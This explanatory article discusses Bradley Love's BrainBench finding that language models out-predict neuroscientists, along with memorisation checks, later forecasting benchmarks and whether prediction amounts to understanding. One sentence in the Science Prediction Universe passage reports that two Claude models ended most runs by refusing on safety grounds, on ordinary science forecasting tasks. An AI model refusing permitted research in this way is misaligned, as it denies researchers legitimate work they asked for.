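# Bradley Love on prediction and understanding in AI-assisted science

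## What did Bradley Love's group test, and what did it find?

Bradley Love is a cognitive scientist whose research group reported in 2024 that large language models (LLMs) predict the results of neuroscience studies better than neuroscientists do. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Love has discussed at length what the finding implies about how much of the published literature is really new, whether a correct forecast amounts to understanding, and what scientists are for if machines forecast better than they do.

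According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Love's earlier work was on models of human learning and decision-making, which he also used to analyse brain scans. He taught at the University of Texas at Austin and then became professor of cognitive and decision sciences at University College London (UCL). In March 2025 he moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States as a senior research scientist, and he now wants to build systems that use LLMs, among other components, to speed up discovery. In touchNEUROLOGY's *BrainGPT*, a podcast interview from November 2024, he called himself "not much of a tools person" but said he had started building one because the literature was growing exponentially, scientists could no longer pull the relevant findings together, and insights were getting lost. He thought it was no longer "a human readable literature". He had always liked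 the picture of the individual scientist connecting the dots, and he said the world he now saw coming was not one he had "necessarily expected or wanted".

Love's commentary is spread across several sources. The most careful statements are in the discussion section of the main paper, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues' *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2024. The paper has thirty-nine authors, and its list of contributions credits the primary writing to Love and Xiaoliang Luo, both then at UCL, so the opinions in it are partly Love's. He speaks for himself in the touchNEUROLOGY interview and in an earlier podcast, Every's *The AI-powered Era of Scientific Discovery Is Here* (2024). He also commented in the press, for instance in Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than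 humans*, gave a talk for the Foresight Institute, and wrote a first-person piece in The Transmitter after moving to Los Alamos.

### How a language model comes to prefer one result over another

An LLM learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's billions of weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. In the interview, Love gave the example of a journal article with a sentence about what the amygdala does, which the model has to complete word by word. He argued that guessing what comes next is easier with some grasp of what the text is about, so this training pushes the model towards the general patterns in the literature.

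A trained model can also measure how surprising a given passage is to it. This measure is perplexity. For an abstract X made up of t tokens,

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing all the tokens before it. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each of these probabilities, averages them, flips the sign and exponentiates. What comes out is the inverse of the model's typical probability per token (strictly, of the geometric mean). A model that gave every token one chance in two would have a perplexity of 2; at one chance in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower means less surprising.

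Luo and his co-authors illustrate the method with two versions of one abstract. Version A, the original, has a perplexity of 1.459, and version B, with an altered finding, has 2.173. The model chooses the version with the lower perplexity, which here is A, the correct answer. These perplexities mean that the model assigned A's tokens a probability of about 0.69 each on average, and B's about 0.46. The difference in perplexity, here 0.714, is used as a measure of the model's confidence, and choices were more accurate when the difference was larger. The numbers are only illustrative, and real abstracts are much less predictable. The paper's plot of one model's perplexities on the original abstracts has axis marks at 5, 10 and 15.

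The researchers give the model each version of the abstract separately, after a line that casts it as a neuroscientist, and then compare the two numbers. They don't ask the model a question or show it both versions together. The versions are identical up to the first altered word, so any difference between the numbers has to come from the altered words and from how well the rest of the abstract follows from them. Text after the first alteration can change the result. In the preprint of the paper, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) traced the comparison token by token for one model and found that, of the abstracts it had misjudged at the first alteration, it judged 20% correctly by the end.

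The group used models whose weights anyone can download because the method needs access to the probabilities inside the model. Love said in the interview that the group also chose them so that other scientists could check and reuse the work.

### BrainBench

Most tests of what LLMs know about science are backward-looking, meaning they ask for accepted facts. Luo and colleagues compare them to a history quiz about the date of the Gettysburg Address. The group designed BrainBench to be forward-looking, like guessing which of two table tennis players will win the next round, where the answer can't be recalled yet and luck plays a part. The test-taker gets two versions of a neuroscience study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and has to pick the real one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

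The abstracts came from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and covered all five of its sections, which range from molecules and cells to behaviour and cognition. The behaviour and cognition section is overrepresented, as it is in the journal. Neuroscientists among the co-authors made 200 test cases. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made another 100 following detailed written instructions. Human experts and GPT-4 checked all 300.

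The background and methods had to stay the same, while the result had to change substantially with as few edits as possible. An editor might swap the roles of two brain regions, or turn a decrease into an increase, and then adjust the rest of the abstract to match. The altered version was supposed to be wrong about the brain but still coherent. The instructions to GPT-4 list several mistakes to avoid. For example, if a brain-imaging study of learning mentions the hippocampus, replacing it with "striatum" may not make the abstract false, because the striatum may also have been active but not reported. Another mistake is to change "decreases" to "increases" but miss the words "this decrease" in the next sentence, which would let any careful reader spot the alteration without knowing neuroscience.

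To test humans, the group recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter and kept 171, excluding those who failed attention checks, never used the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. Each participant judged nine abstracts, six made by experts and three by GPT-4, and rated their confidence and expertise on each. The researchers excluded any trial in which the participant recognised the study. That left 1,011 answers on the 200 expert-made cases, or about five per case.

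The participants had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience. They were 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or academic staff, 18 predoctoral students, 12 research scientists and four others. In the interview, Love described the comparison as one with "neuroscience professors", but professors made up at most a quarter of the sample.

### The scores

The main comparison included 15 models from four families: Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. On the 200 expert-made cases, the models averaged 81.4% and the human experts averaged 63.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models beat chance by more than twice as much as the experts did. All 15 models beat the human average, both overall and in every subfield. Results were similar on the cases made by GPT-4.

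To address the objection that most participants were judging studies outside their specialty, the group looked only at the fifth of answers where people had rated their own expertise highest. Accuracy rose to 66.2%, still 15 points below the models. This is a weaker test of specialists than it may seem. According to the preprint's supplement, the top fifth began at a self-rating of around 50 out of 100, so it must have included many people who did not consider themselves particularly expert on the study in front of them. The BrainBench results don't show whether the few researchers who work on the exact question in a given abstract would beat the models.

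| Test-taker | Accuracy on BrainBench |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 63% |
| Human experts | 63.4% |
| Human experts, top fifth of answers by self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| Average of the 15 models | 81.4% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.5% |
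| Mistral-7B | 83% |
| BrainGPT (Mistral-7B with further training on neuroscience) | 86% |

Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) did about as well as models with 70 or 180 billion. Smaller models scored lower, except for Phi-3, a Microsoft model from April 2024, whose result Luo and colleagues attributed to the quality of its training data. Perhaps the most surprising result came from the smallest model in the table, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 design. Trained from scratch only on neuroscience papers, it roughly matched the human experts.

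Models tuned for conversation did worse than the base models they were built from. Across six pairs, the difference was probably between 2 and 4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suspect that tuning a model to chat impairs its scientific inference, though they offer no direct evidence for this. The result is awkward in practice, since most scientists would use the chat version.

### BrainGPT

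BrainGPT is the name of both Love's project to build language models for neuroscience and the model his group trained further on the field's papers. The group started with Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. They collected 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles published between 2002 and 2022 in 100 journals, 1.3 billion tokens in all, and kept back a tenth for validation. They then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of small added matrices. These contained about 629 million new weights, or 8% of the model's total. Training took two passes through the data at roughly 65 GPU-hours each, which an ordinary university laboratory could manage.

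Accuracy on BrainBench rose from 83% to 86%, or six more correct choices out of 200. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the test they report is on the perplexity of the correct abstracts, which shifted markedly, and not on the number of correct choices. A score of around 85% on 200 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gain in accuracy alone is suggestive at best. Love also played down the gain, saying in the interview that the models had become only a few per cent better because they already had so much of the knowledge in them.

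General-purpose models not built specifically for neuroscience were already well ahead of the experts before any extra training, which may be the more interesting result.

### What a choice between two outcomes leaves out

The original plan for BrainGPT, made before there were any results, was more ambitious than BrainBench. The summary of Love's Foresight Institute talk, *Advancing Neuroscience Using Large Language Models*, describes a tool that takes a researcher's proposed study design and generates the likely patterns of data. In BrainBench, the model is given two candidate outcomes, one of which is certain to be true, and only has to rate one as more likely than the other. It can score a point even if it rates both as quite improbable. A scientist planning an experiment has no such list, and coming up with the right possibility is often the hard part. Luo and colleagues present the two-way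 choice as a first step, and expect later systems to generate a range of possible results and judge how likely each one is.

The format also doesn't test predictions of effect size. Picking "increases" over "decreases" earns full marks whether the effect is large or barely detectable, but researchers need to estimate its size to decide how many animals or volunteers to test.

Perplexity rises with any kind of surprise, whether a clumsy phrase or an unlikely finding. The altered abstracts had been edited and the originals had not, so the models may have picked up on awkward wording. The scientists who wrote the originals also knew their results when they wrote the opening sentences, and may have framed the background to suit. To test the first worry, the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods. Accuracy dropped sharply, so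 awkward wording in the edited sentences cannot explain most of the models' success. The second worry remains, because this test removed any hints in the background along with the legitimate information.

Later work suggests how much the format may matter. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 405 prediction tasks based on physics, biology and chemistry studies that came out after March 2025. The models were much newer than those in Love's study and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks were multiple choice with three or four options, free text, or numerical, where the answer had to fall within a range set by experts. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple choice and lowest on numerical tasks. Overall, the models got between 14% and 26% right, compared with about 20% for human experts.

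SciPredict differs from BrainBench in more than dropping the two-way choice, so that change alone can't account for the gap between 81% on BrainBench and 26% on SciPredict. SciPredict's questions cover other sciences as well as biology, its makers wanted them to be hard, and the models answered in words, whereas BrainBench uses the models' probabilities. Stronger models have also come out since. But the models' lead over human experts, which was 18 points on BrainBench, shrinks to a few points for the best models on SciPredict and disappears for the weakest. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) provides similar evidence from a separate benchmark called CUSP.

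Nobody appears to have published a BrainBench score for any of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The 15 models in the main comparison date from November 2022 to September 2023, and Phi-3 is the most recent one with a reported result. Love's group has kept using the test, but with small models of the old GPT-2 design. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained some of these on neuroscience text with the letters in reverse order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, corrected errors in that experiment and trained 27 more. In both papers the models again matched or beat the human experts.

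Part of the reason for the gap is technical. The companies behind the strongest commercial models do not release their weights, so outsiders cannot compute perplexities as the method requires. They could instead ask such a model which abstract is real, but Luo and colleagues warn that answers to prompts may be less reliable than the underlying probabilities, and the score would not be comparable with the old ones. Newer open models may have already seen the test material. A model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and on BrainBench too, which has been public on the code-sharing site GitHub for two years. In the original study, the known training cutoffs all fell in 2022, before the test abstracts appeared, and the group's checks found no sign that the models had memorised them. A fair test of newer models would need fresh abstracts.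 The group expected to need such updates, and had GPT-4 write a third of the cases partly to make them easier.

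## What does it say about the literature that its results can be predicted?

If a model can pick out a study's real result without having seen it, the earlier literature must already contain some information about that result. Love's explanation starts from how messy neuroscience papers are. Luo and colleagues list reasons why forecasting in the field should be hard: a question may have thousands of relevant papers, any one study may be noisy and fail to replicate, and laboratories use very different methods to study everything from molecules to behaviour. But a lesion study in rats and a brain-imaging study in people may both contain some information about what the same brain region does, so a system that takes in all the studies could recover a pattern that no single paper establishes.

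A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose that 101 studies address the same yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. A single study will mislead its reader 40% of the time, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Each paper an LLM is trained on shifts its weights a little, and shifts in the same direction add up, although training doesn't literally count votes. The calculation fails if the studies share a flaw, such as a popular method that misleads everyone in the same way, because additional studies would then repeat the mistake.

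Love thinks human experts miss much of the pattern because they read too narrowly. In the touchNEUROLOGY interview, he said a scientist might follow a certain author and not read in other areas, whereas the models are "pulling across everything".

### Hallucination as generalisation

LLMs are notorious for hallucinating, or making up facts and citations. Luo and colleagues argue that the underlying tendency to mix information from many sources is a virtue in forecasting. Love's example in the interview was the title of a paper that nobody wrote, but that the supposed author plausibly could have written. The model produced it by following a general pattern. That is a failure when the user wants a real reference, but a forecaster has to extend the pattern because the result of a new experiment can't be looked up. According to the summary of Love's Foresight Institute talk, BrainGPT should not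 summarise or retrieve articles, because LLMs often confabulate when they do.

In the interview Love went further and said that in forecasting "there really isn't hallucination". This seems too generous. The models chose wrongly on almost one abstract in five. A wrong forecast that fits the pattern is much the same error as the invented title, but nobody can catch it until someone runs the experiment. BrainBench also hides the problem, because the models only compare two texts that already exist. A system that writes its own list of possible results, as the group hopes to build, could make things up again.

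### Did the models recall the answers?

Accuracy dropped sharply when the models were given only the altered sentences, so the rest of the abstract must help. To test whether any neuroscience text would help, Luo and colleagues moved result sentences into other abstracts from the same subfield, so that a finding about fear learning might follow the methods of a study of attention. They report that accuracy was lower than with the right abstract but higher than with no context. Some of the benefit therefore comes from general cues about the subfield, and some from the particular study's background and methods, which is the only part that looks like forecasting that study's result.

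The abstracts might also have been in the models' training data. The group checked for memorisation with zlib, a program that compresses text by exploiting repeated strings and has no knowledge of any subject. They divided zlib's measure of a passage's complexity by the model's perplexity. A high ratio means the passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, which suggests the model has memorised it. The BrainBench abstracts showed no signs of memorisation, unlike the Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in the training data.

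This check can detect a text that a model has seen many times, but not one it has seen once. For some models the group knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and the ratios for those papers overlapped heavily with the ratios for papers that were not. Luo and colleagues suspect that a paper seen once leaves only a general pattern in the model, which they present as a hypothesis for future work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* provides some support for this hypothesis. It introduces the CUSP benchmark, which covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did only one to four percentage points better on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training cutoff than on questions about later ones.

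If the models had learned the answers from preprints, papers from early 2023 should have been easier for them than papers from late 2023, because more of the early papers' preprints would have appeared before training ended. For the three largest models, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03. With 200 abstracts, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance, so this rules out a large effect from preprints but not a small one.

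The best evidence against recall comes from the small GPT-2 models, which the group trained from scratch on journal articles published up to 2022. The training data left out preprints and the test abstracts, so the models cannot have seen the answers. The main paper calls the result "superhuman", which is true of the 774-million-parameter version, but the 124-million-parameter version only matched the experts. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, found that training the smaller model from scratch was less effective until they built a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, from neuroscience papers.

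So a model can beat the experts by almost 9 points even when recall is impossible. The larger models scored about 9 points higher still, and the experiment can't rule out that recall contributed to that gap. Taken with the other checks, though, the experiment makes recall an unlikely explanation for most of the models' success.

### Is most science unoriginal?

In a comment to Times Higher Education in November 2024, Love said the models' success suggests that "a great deal of science is not truly novel", and wondered whether scientists were being innovative enough. In the touchNEUROLOGY interview that month, he called the literature "somewhat redundant". He added that scientists might find it disconcerting that most of what they publish maybe "didn't even have to be", since thousands of earlier findings pointed the same way. The paper he published with 38 co-authors is more cautious than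 these remarks. It says only that people might view a result as an incremental advance if an LLM predicted it with high confidence.

The BrainBench scores give some idea of how much "a great deal" might be. The models averaged 81.4%, about what someone would score by knowing the answer in 63% of cases and tossing a coin for the rest. By the same calculation, the human experts knew the answer in about 27% of cases. Taken at face value, the models' score means the literature was enough to settle well over half of the choices.

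There are good reasons to doubt that the literature is as predictable as the test makes it appear. The test supplies the correct result as one of two options, and the low scores of newer models on the harder tasks of Sehwag and colleagues would suggest that many results are hard to predict. The abstracts are also written by authors who already know the result and can make it look more foreseeable than it was when they planned the study.

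BrainBench also gives the test-taker the question and the method, which are often the most original parts of a study. A clever experiment can have a result that many people would guess after reading the design.

Scientists may still have needed to run the studies whose results were predictable. By Love's account, single studies are unreliable, and the pattern emerges only because so many of them overlap. The models learned from the same redundancy he regrets. A forecast that is right four times in five is also not reliable enough to base a medical treatment on, so someone would still have to run the experiment. Love's complaint is more convincing as a criticism of scientists who present predictable results as discoveries than as a criticism of repetition.

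### Published results and true results

BrainBench counts an answer as correct if it matches what the study reported, even if the finding later fails to replicate. Journals tend to favour clear, positive results, and a model trained on journals will learn that preference along with facts about the brain. Training on more papers doesn't average out this bias, because the papers share it. A high score could therefore come from learning how brains work or from learning what neuroscientists publish, and probably reflects some of both.

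Nobody seems to have made this criticism of BrainBench in print, and Love's group doesn't appear to have compared the models' choices with the outcomes of replication attempts. Love said in the interview that the models calculate how likely a result is given a study's method, and whether it fits the pattern of the larger literature, which leaves the question open.

A similar worry has come up in social science. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that an LLM asked to predict people's behaviour draws on learned patterns of language rather than performing statistical inference. It also asks whether tuning a model on human data produces a more general model of behaviour or just "a more specialized mimic".

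BrainGPT's extra training in neuroscience greatly lowered its perplexity on real abstracts but raised its accuracy by only three points. The small gain makes sense because the two versions of an abstract share most of their words, so familiarity with the field's prose should lower the perplexity of both by similar amounts. The models' success is therefore unlikely to come mainly from knowing how neuroscientists write. But this doesn't show whether they have learned which results are true or which ones get published.

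To separate the two, researchers need outcomes that no journal has selected. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) provide some from another field. They had LLMs propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the modified programs, and kept the results whether or not the changes helped. Half of the prompts asked for a change that would make performance worse, so that the results would include both improvements and declines. Five models then forecast the new score from the task, the existing code and the proposed change.

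The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, 69%. So LLMs can forecast results that have never been through a journal, at least in machine learning. The models were worse at forecasting the size of a change. Actual outcomes accounted for only about half of the variation in Opus 5.5's forecasts (R² = 0.49), and all five models underestimated large changes.

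*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tries something similar in fields closer to neuroscience, with 116 tasks based on experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The outcome stays hidden until the model commits to a prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, so only 28 tasks have scores for all thirteen set-ups in the comparison.

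### Would step-by-step reasoning help?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Luo and colleagues guess that this would not help BrainGPT. They argue that working through the steps should improve forecasting in neuroscience if it were like deduction, but they suspect that it depends instead on "many noisy intertwined signals across subfields". Steps might not help in that case because a written argument can hold only a few considerations, and a model that relies on it may lose the many weak ones.

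They submitted the paper in March 2024, before companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The guess still seems to be untested in neuroscience. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, found no work that directly evaluates models' step-by-step reasoning in that field.

Evidence from other fields is mixed, but most of it suggests that reasoning helps strong models somewhat. When Bansal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from lowest to highest, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the two weakest models. Reasoning may help more in machine learning than in neuroscience, because it is much easier to work out on paper, at least partly, what a change to a program will do than what a change to a brain will do.

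*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had models forecast which research ideas would turn out better. Reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, and GPT-5 also improved with more reasoning, though each increase helped less. Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, got almost 3 points worse when told to reason first. A small Qwen3 model trained directly on past outcomes, with no written reasoning, scored 63.4% on a separate test set. Four versions trained to reason first scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, and two of them did worse than the model that didn't reason. This gives some support to Love's group, because most of the skill seems to have come from learning past results.

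Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts raised models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. On CUSP, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach out of four in 79% of cases. When it predicted whether a given advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

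The group's guess that reasoning will not help now looks too strong for scientific forecasting in general, but the idea behind it has held up better. Reasoning improves forecasts when the model is good at it, but the gains are modest, and a model can reason well about how something might work and still forecast badly.

### Mathematics

Luo and colleagues also guessed that their approach might help less in mathematics, which relies heavily on deduction, than in fields that rely more on patterns. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language in which a computer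 checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof refutes the broad version of the guess, that LLMs have less to offer mathematics because mathematics depends on deduction. It doesn't affect the narrower claim about forecasting results from patterns in the literature. A BrainBench for mathematics would test whether a model can tell which of two statements is the real theorem. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but they lacked a proof, and comparing the perplexity of two statements would not have given them one.

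## Does forecasting a result amount to understanding it?

A proof explains why a theorem is true, but BrainGPT's perplexities only rank one abstract above another. A scientist could therefore accept all its forecasts and still not know why any of the results occurred. Whether the model itself understands the results is a separate question, and some of Love's statements suggest that it does while others suggest that it doesn't.

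In the touchNEUROLOGY interview, Love said that a model builds "some kind of internal understanding" of the scientific literature by learning to predict the next word. He granted that people might not call this understanding, and that "you could have reasonable debates about that". But he compared the training to natural selection, another simple process that has led to many unexpected things.

The comparison with natural selection is a fair answer to people who think that a system trained only to guess the next word can't have learned anything deeper. But it gives little evidence about what these models did learn, since natural selection produced both ornithologists who can explain migration and birds that migrate well without being able to explain it.

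The BrainBench paper ends more modestly, with the line "Prediction is very important, but not everything." Luo and colleagues think LLMs will probably replace people at prediction, but they "foresee a role for human experts in providing the accompanying scientific explanations".

These positions are compatible if a model can have part of what people mean by understanding. Someone who understands a result can explain it and reason from it to new cases. BrainBench tests something like reasoning about new cases, but it doesn't test explanation. On this reading, the models have something like an experienced researcher's hunch. Luo and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that years of papers, conferences and data give scientists intuitions about how a proposed study will turn out. They expect explaining to remain a human job, but the paper gives no argument for this, and their results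 are not evidence either way.

Love doesn't seem to have written an essay on the question. The closest thing is a talk from March 2024, *Taming the neuroscience literature with explanatory and predictive models*, which he shared on Bluesky. Its chapter titles list "process models" under "theoretical, explanatory" and BrainGPT under "models as tools", with the label "predictive". So he seems to have regarded BrainGPT as a tool for scientists rather than a theory of the brain.

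### What an explanatory model can add

A 2019 post on Love's blog describes a case where an explanatory model changed how a predictable result was interpreted. Seventy laboratories, including his, analysed the same brain scans of more than a hundred people who were accepting or refusing gambles on a coin flip. Each laboratory judged whether the data supported nine hypotheses. Based on earlier studies, Love's team expected activity in two brain regions to rise with the amount a person could win.

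When the team looked only at gains and losses, the data supported five of the nine hypotheses. The researchers then added a measure of how sure each person was likely to be about each gamble,

p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of accepting, which they estimated from the person's choices. The measure is 0 when the decision is certain and −1 when it is a toss-up. With this term in the analysis, two of the five effects were no longer significant, and the team concluded that they had probably been misleading.

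A forecaster that followed the pattern of the literature would have predicted both effects, and the simpler analysis would have confirmed those predictions. The team found the problem because its theory of what people were doing in the scanner included confidence as well as money.

### Training on reversed text

Love's group has also tested whether LLMs learn the way people do. Luo, Ramscar and Love trained GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters from scratch on the papers collected for BrainGPT. At each size, they trained one model on normal text and another on text with all the characters in reverse order, so that "amygdala" became "aladgyma". They also tested the backward models on BrainBench in reverse, so the end of each abstract came before the background and methods.

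The backward models did slightly better than the forward ones, though the difference was not significant. Both kinds improved with size, so the backward models also went from matching the human experts to beating them. With only three pairs of models, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it clearly shows that the models don't need text in its natural order.

No person could learn neuroscience by reading neuroscience text backwards. The authors conclude that LLMs are "general pattern learning machines", which can extract any patterns that help them predict, in language or anything else. They point out that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, also do well at forecasting weather and designing proteins. People learn language through their senses and dealing with other people, under limits on memory and attention that don't apply to a transformer. The authors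 therefore warn against treating an LLM's success with language as evidence that it works like a human mind.

They also reject the label "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for systems that string words together without grasping their meaning. Love summarized on Bluesky that LLMs are neither stochastic parrots nor "faithful models of human language processing".

Models and people mostly found different abstracts difficult, which suggests that they reached their answers in different ways. The difficulty of abstracts for one GPT-2 model had an average correlation of 0.69 with their difficulty for another. The correlation with human difficulty was only 0.13 for forward models and 0.05 for backward ones. Noise must be part of the reason, because only about five people judged each abstract. Still, the low correlations cast some doubt on the BrainBench paper's comparison of the models to expert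 intuition. Models and experts may both learn from long exposure to the literature, but they seem to learn different things from it.

In the first experiment, the backward models had clearly higher perplexities, and the authors suggested that this was because human language evolved for listening in one direction. They later changed their minds. In *Backwards Compatible*, a blog post from May 2025, Love and Luo explain that the order shouldn't matter in theory, because of the chain rule of probability:

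P(the, cat) = P(the) · P(cat | the) = P(cat) · P(the | cat)

Suppose "the" comes first 10% of the time, and "cat" follows it in 2% of those cases. The phrase "the cat" then has a probability of 0.2%. We can also calculate this backwards. If "cat" comes second 0.4% of the time and "the" precedes it in half of those cases, the probability is again 0.2%. A model that had learned the true probabilities would give a text the same perplexity in any order.

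The group trained new models on text in which they reversed the order of the tokens instead of the characters. This time the forward and backward models had similar perplexities, though those of the forward models were consistently a little lower. Models trained on randomly shuffled tokens did much worse. The researchers traced the discrepancies to biases in how the models weigh different parts of a text. Forward and backward models, for example, gave extra weight to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the text, whatever the tokens meant. Love and Luo suggest that such inconsistencies could signal deeper problems, such as hallucination.

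The reversed-text experiments are good evidence that the models don't learn the way humans do. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because reversed text contains the same information, and a model trained on it could have learned the same facts about the amygdala. The group also didn't test whether the models had learned general principles or a large collection of separate regularities.

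### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A physics experiment tested whether forecasting a result amounts to understanding it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer on them. Anthony Zador, who runs a neuroscience laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, describes what happened in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), an essay for The Transmitter.

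The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had discovered this law should have given forces that fit it everywhere. The forces it gave were nonsense, and they implied a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data the researchers looked at. Zador concludes that the model had put together a patchwork of rules of thumb, each good enough for the solar systems it was trained on.

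He compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by adding circles upon circles. Zador says predictions barely improved when Newton replaced this system. He leaves out Kepler, whose elliptical orbits came in between and made predictions much more accurate. But his point holds for the step from Kepler to Newton. Newton's law improved predictions for the planets only modestly, but it also covered falling apples and the tides.

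A test of planetary positions would hardly have distinguished Kepler's laws from Newton's theory, and BrainBench has the same limitation. Its abstracts come from the same field as the training data and were published only slightly later, so a model could do well with a patchwork of rules. Understanding should matter most for experiments unlike anything in the literature, and BrainBench contains few, if any.

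Vafa's transformer was trained only on orbits, though, while Love's models were trained on neuroscience papers, which also contain the field's theories. These models don't have to rediscover the theories from data, but Love's group doesn't appear to have tested whether they use them when they forecast. One test would be to write pairs of abstracts that depend on the same mechanism. If a model predicts that a drug will impair memory by blocking a receptor, and it is using that mechanism, it should also predict that the effect will disappear in animals that lack the receptor.

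Zador calls the ability to reduce many observations to a short description "compression", and thinks it lets people run a theory in their heads. He concedes that the public might not miss this kind of understanding. The United States spends about 250 times as much on its two main science agencies as on its arts endowment, and he thinks the reason is science's practical benefits rather than the beauty of understanding. He argues that understanding is valuable because it can be applied to other problems. For example, a model of decision-making that began in experiments on perception later explained the activity of single neurons.

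Zador wrote in April 2026 that AI models "have not yet learned to explain". That was probably too sweeping then, and since November it has certainly been wrong for mathematics, because Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives the full reasons for the result. It may still be true of models that predict brain activity, his main subject.

### Oracles and theories

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a good predictor can lack. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Newton's law of gravitation meets this criterion because scientists can see from the formula that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A simple model of a neuron in the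 visual system can meet it too. If the model adds up the light falling on the part of the visual field that excites the neuron, a scientist can tell without calculating that more light there means a stronger response.

De Regt and Dennis Dieks contrast such theories with an oracle, a black box that makes perfect predictions. They argue that an oracle would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it reached its predictions. By this standard, BrainGPT is a fallible oracle. Scientists can inspect all its weights, but they can't tell from them in advance which of two results it will favour.

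Chirimuuta's main claim is that prediction and understanding now trade off against each other in parts of neuroscience. Twenty years earlier, the models that best predicted the responses of neurons in the visual and motor areas were often simple enough to understand. Artificial neural networks now predict these responses much better. They can approximate almost any relationship between two sets of data, but the relationship is spread across their weights, where scientists can't easily read it. Chirimuuta limits the claim to models of what neurons compute, and says it doesn't automatically extend to other uses of machine learning.

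The tradeoff between explanation and prediction doesn't apply neatly to Love's work. A laboratory that replaces a simple model of a neuron with a neural network gives up an explanation to get better predictions. But there was never a simple formula for forecasting neuroscience results, so scientists who consult BrainGPT give up no explanation and can keep their theories. The loss would come later, if they stopped looking for explanations because the forecasts were good enough.

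There is also a case for judging predictive models by different standards. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) treats them as technological devices that help people make decisions, and asks whether they are adequate for that purpose. This fits Love's description of BrainGPT as a tool, but it fits less well with his remark about internal understanding, which a tool doesn't need.

### Are simple explanations still possible?

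Love seems to doubt that the explanations scientists want always exist. According to Every's summary of its July 2024 podcast with him, they discussed why clean scientific explanations "may be a thing of the past" and the limits of people's intuitive understanding of the brain. One chapter is about why humans are drawn to simple explanations. These descriptions are the podcast's, not quotations from Love.

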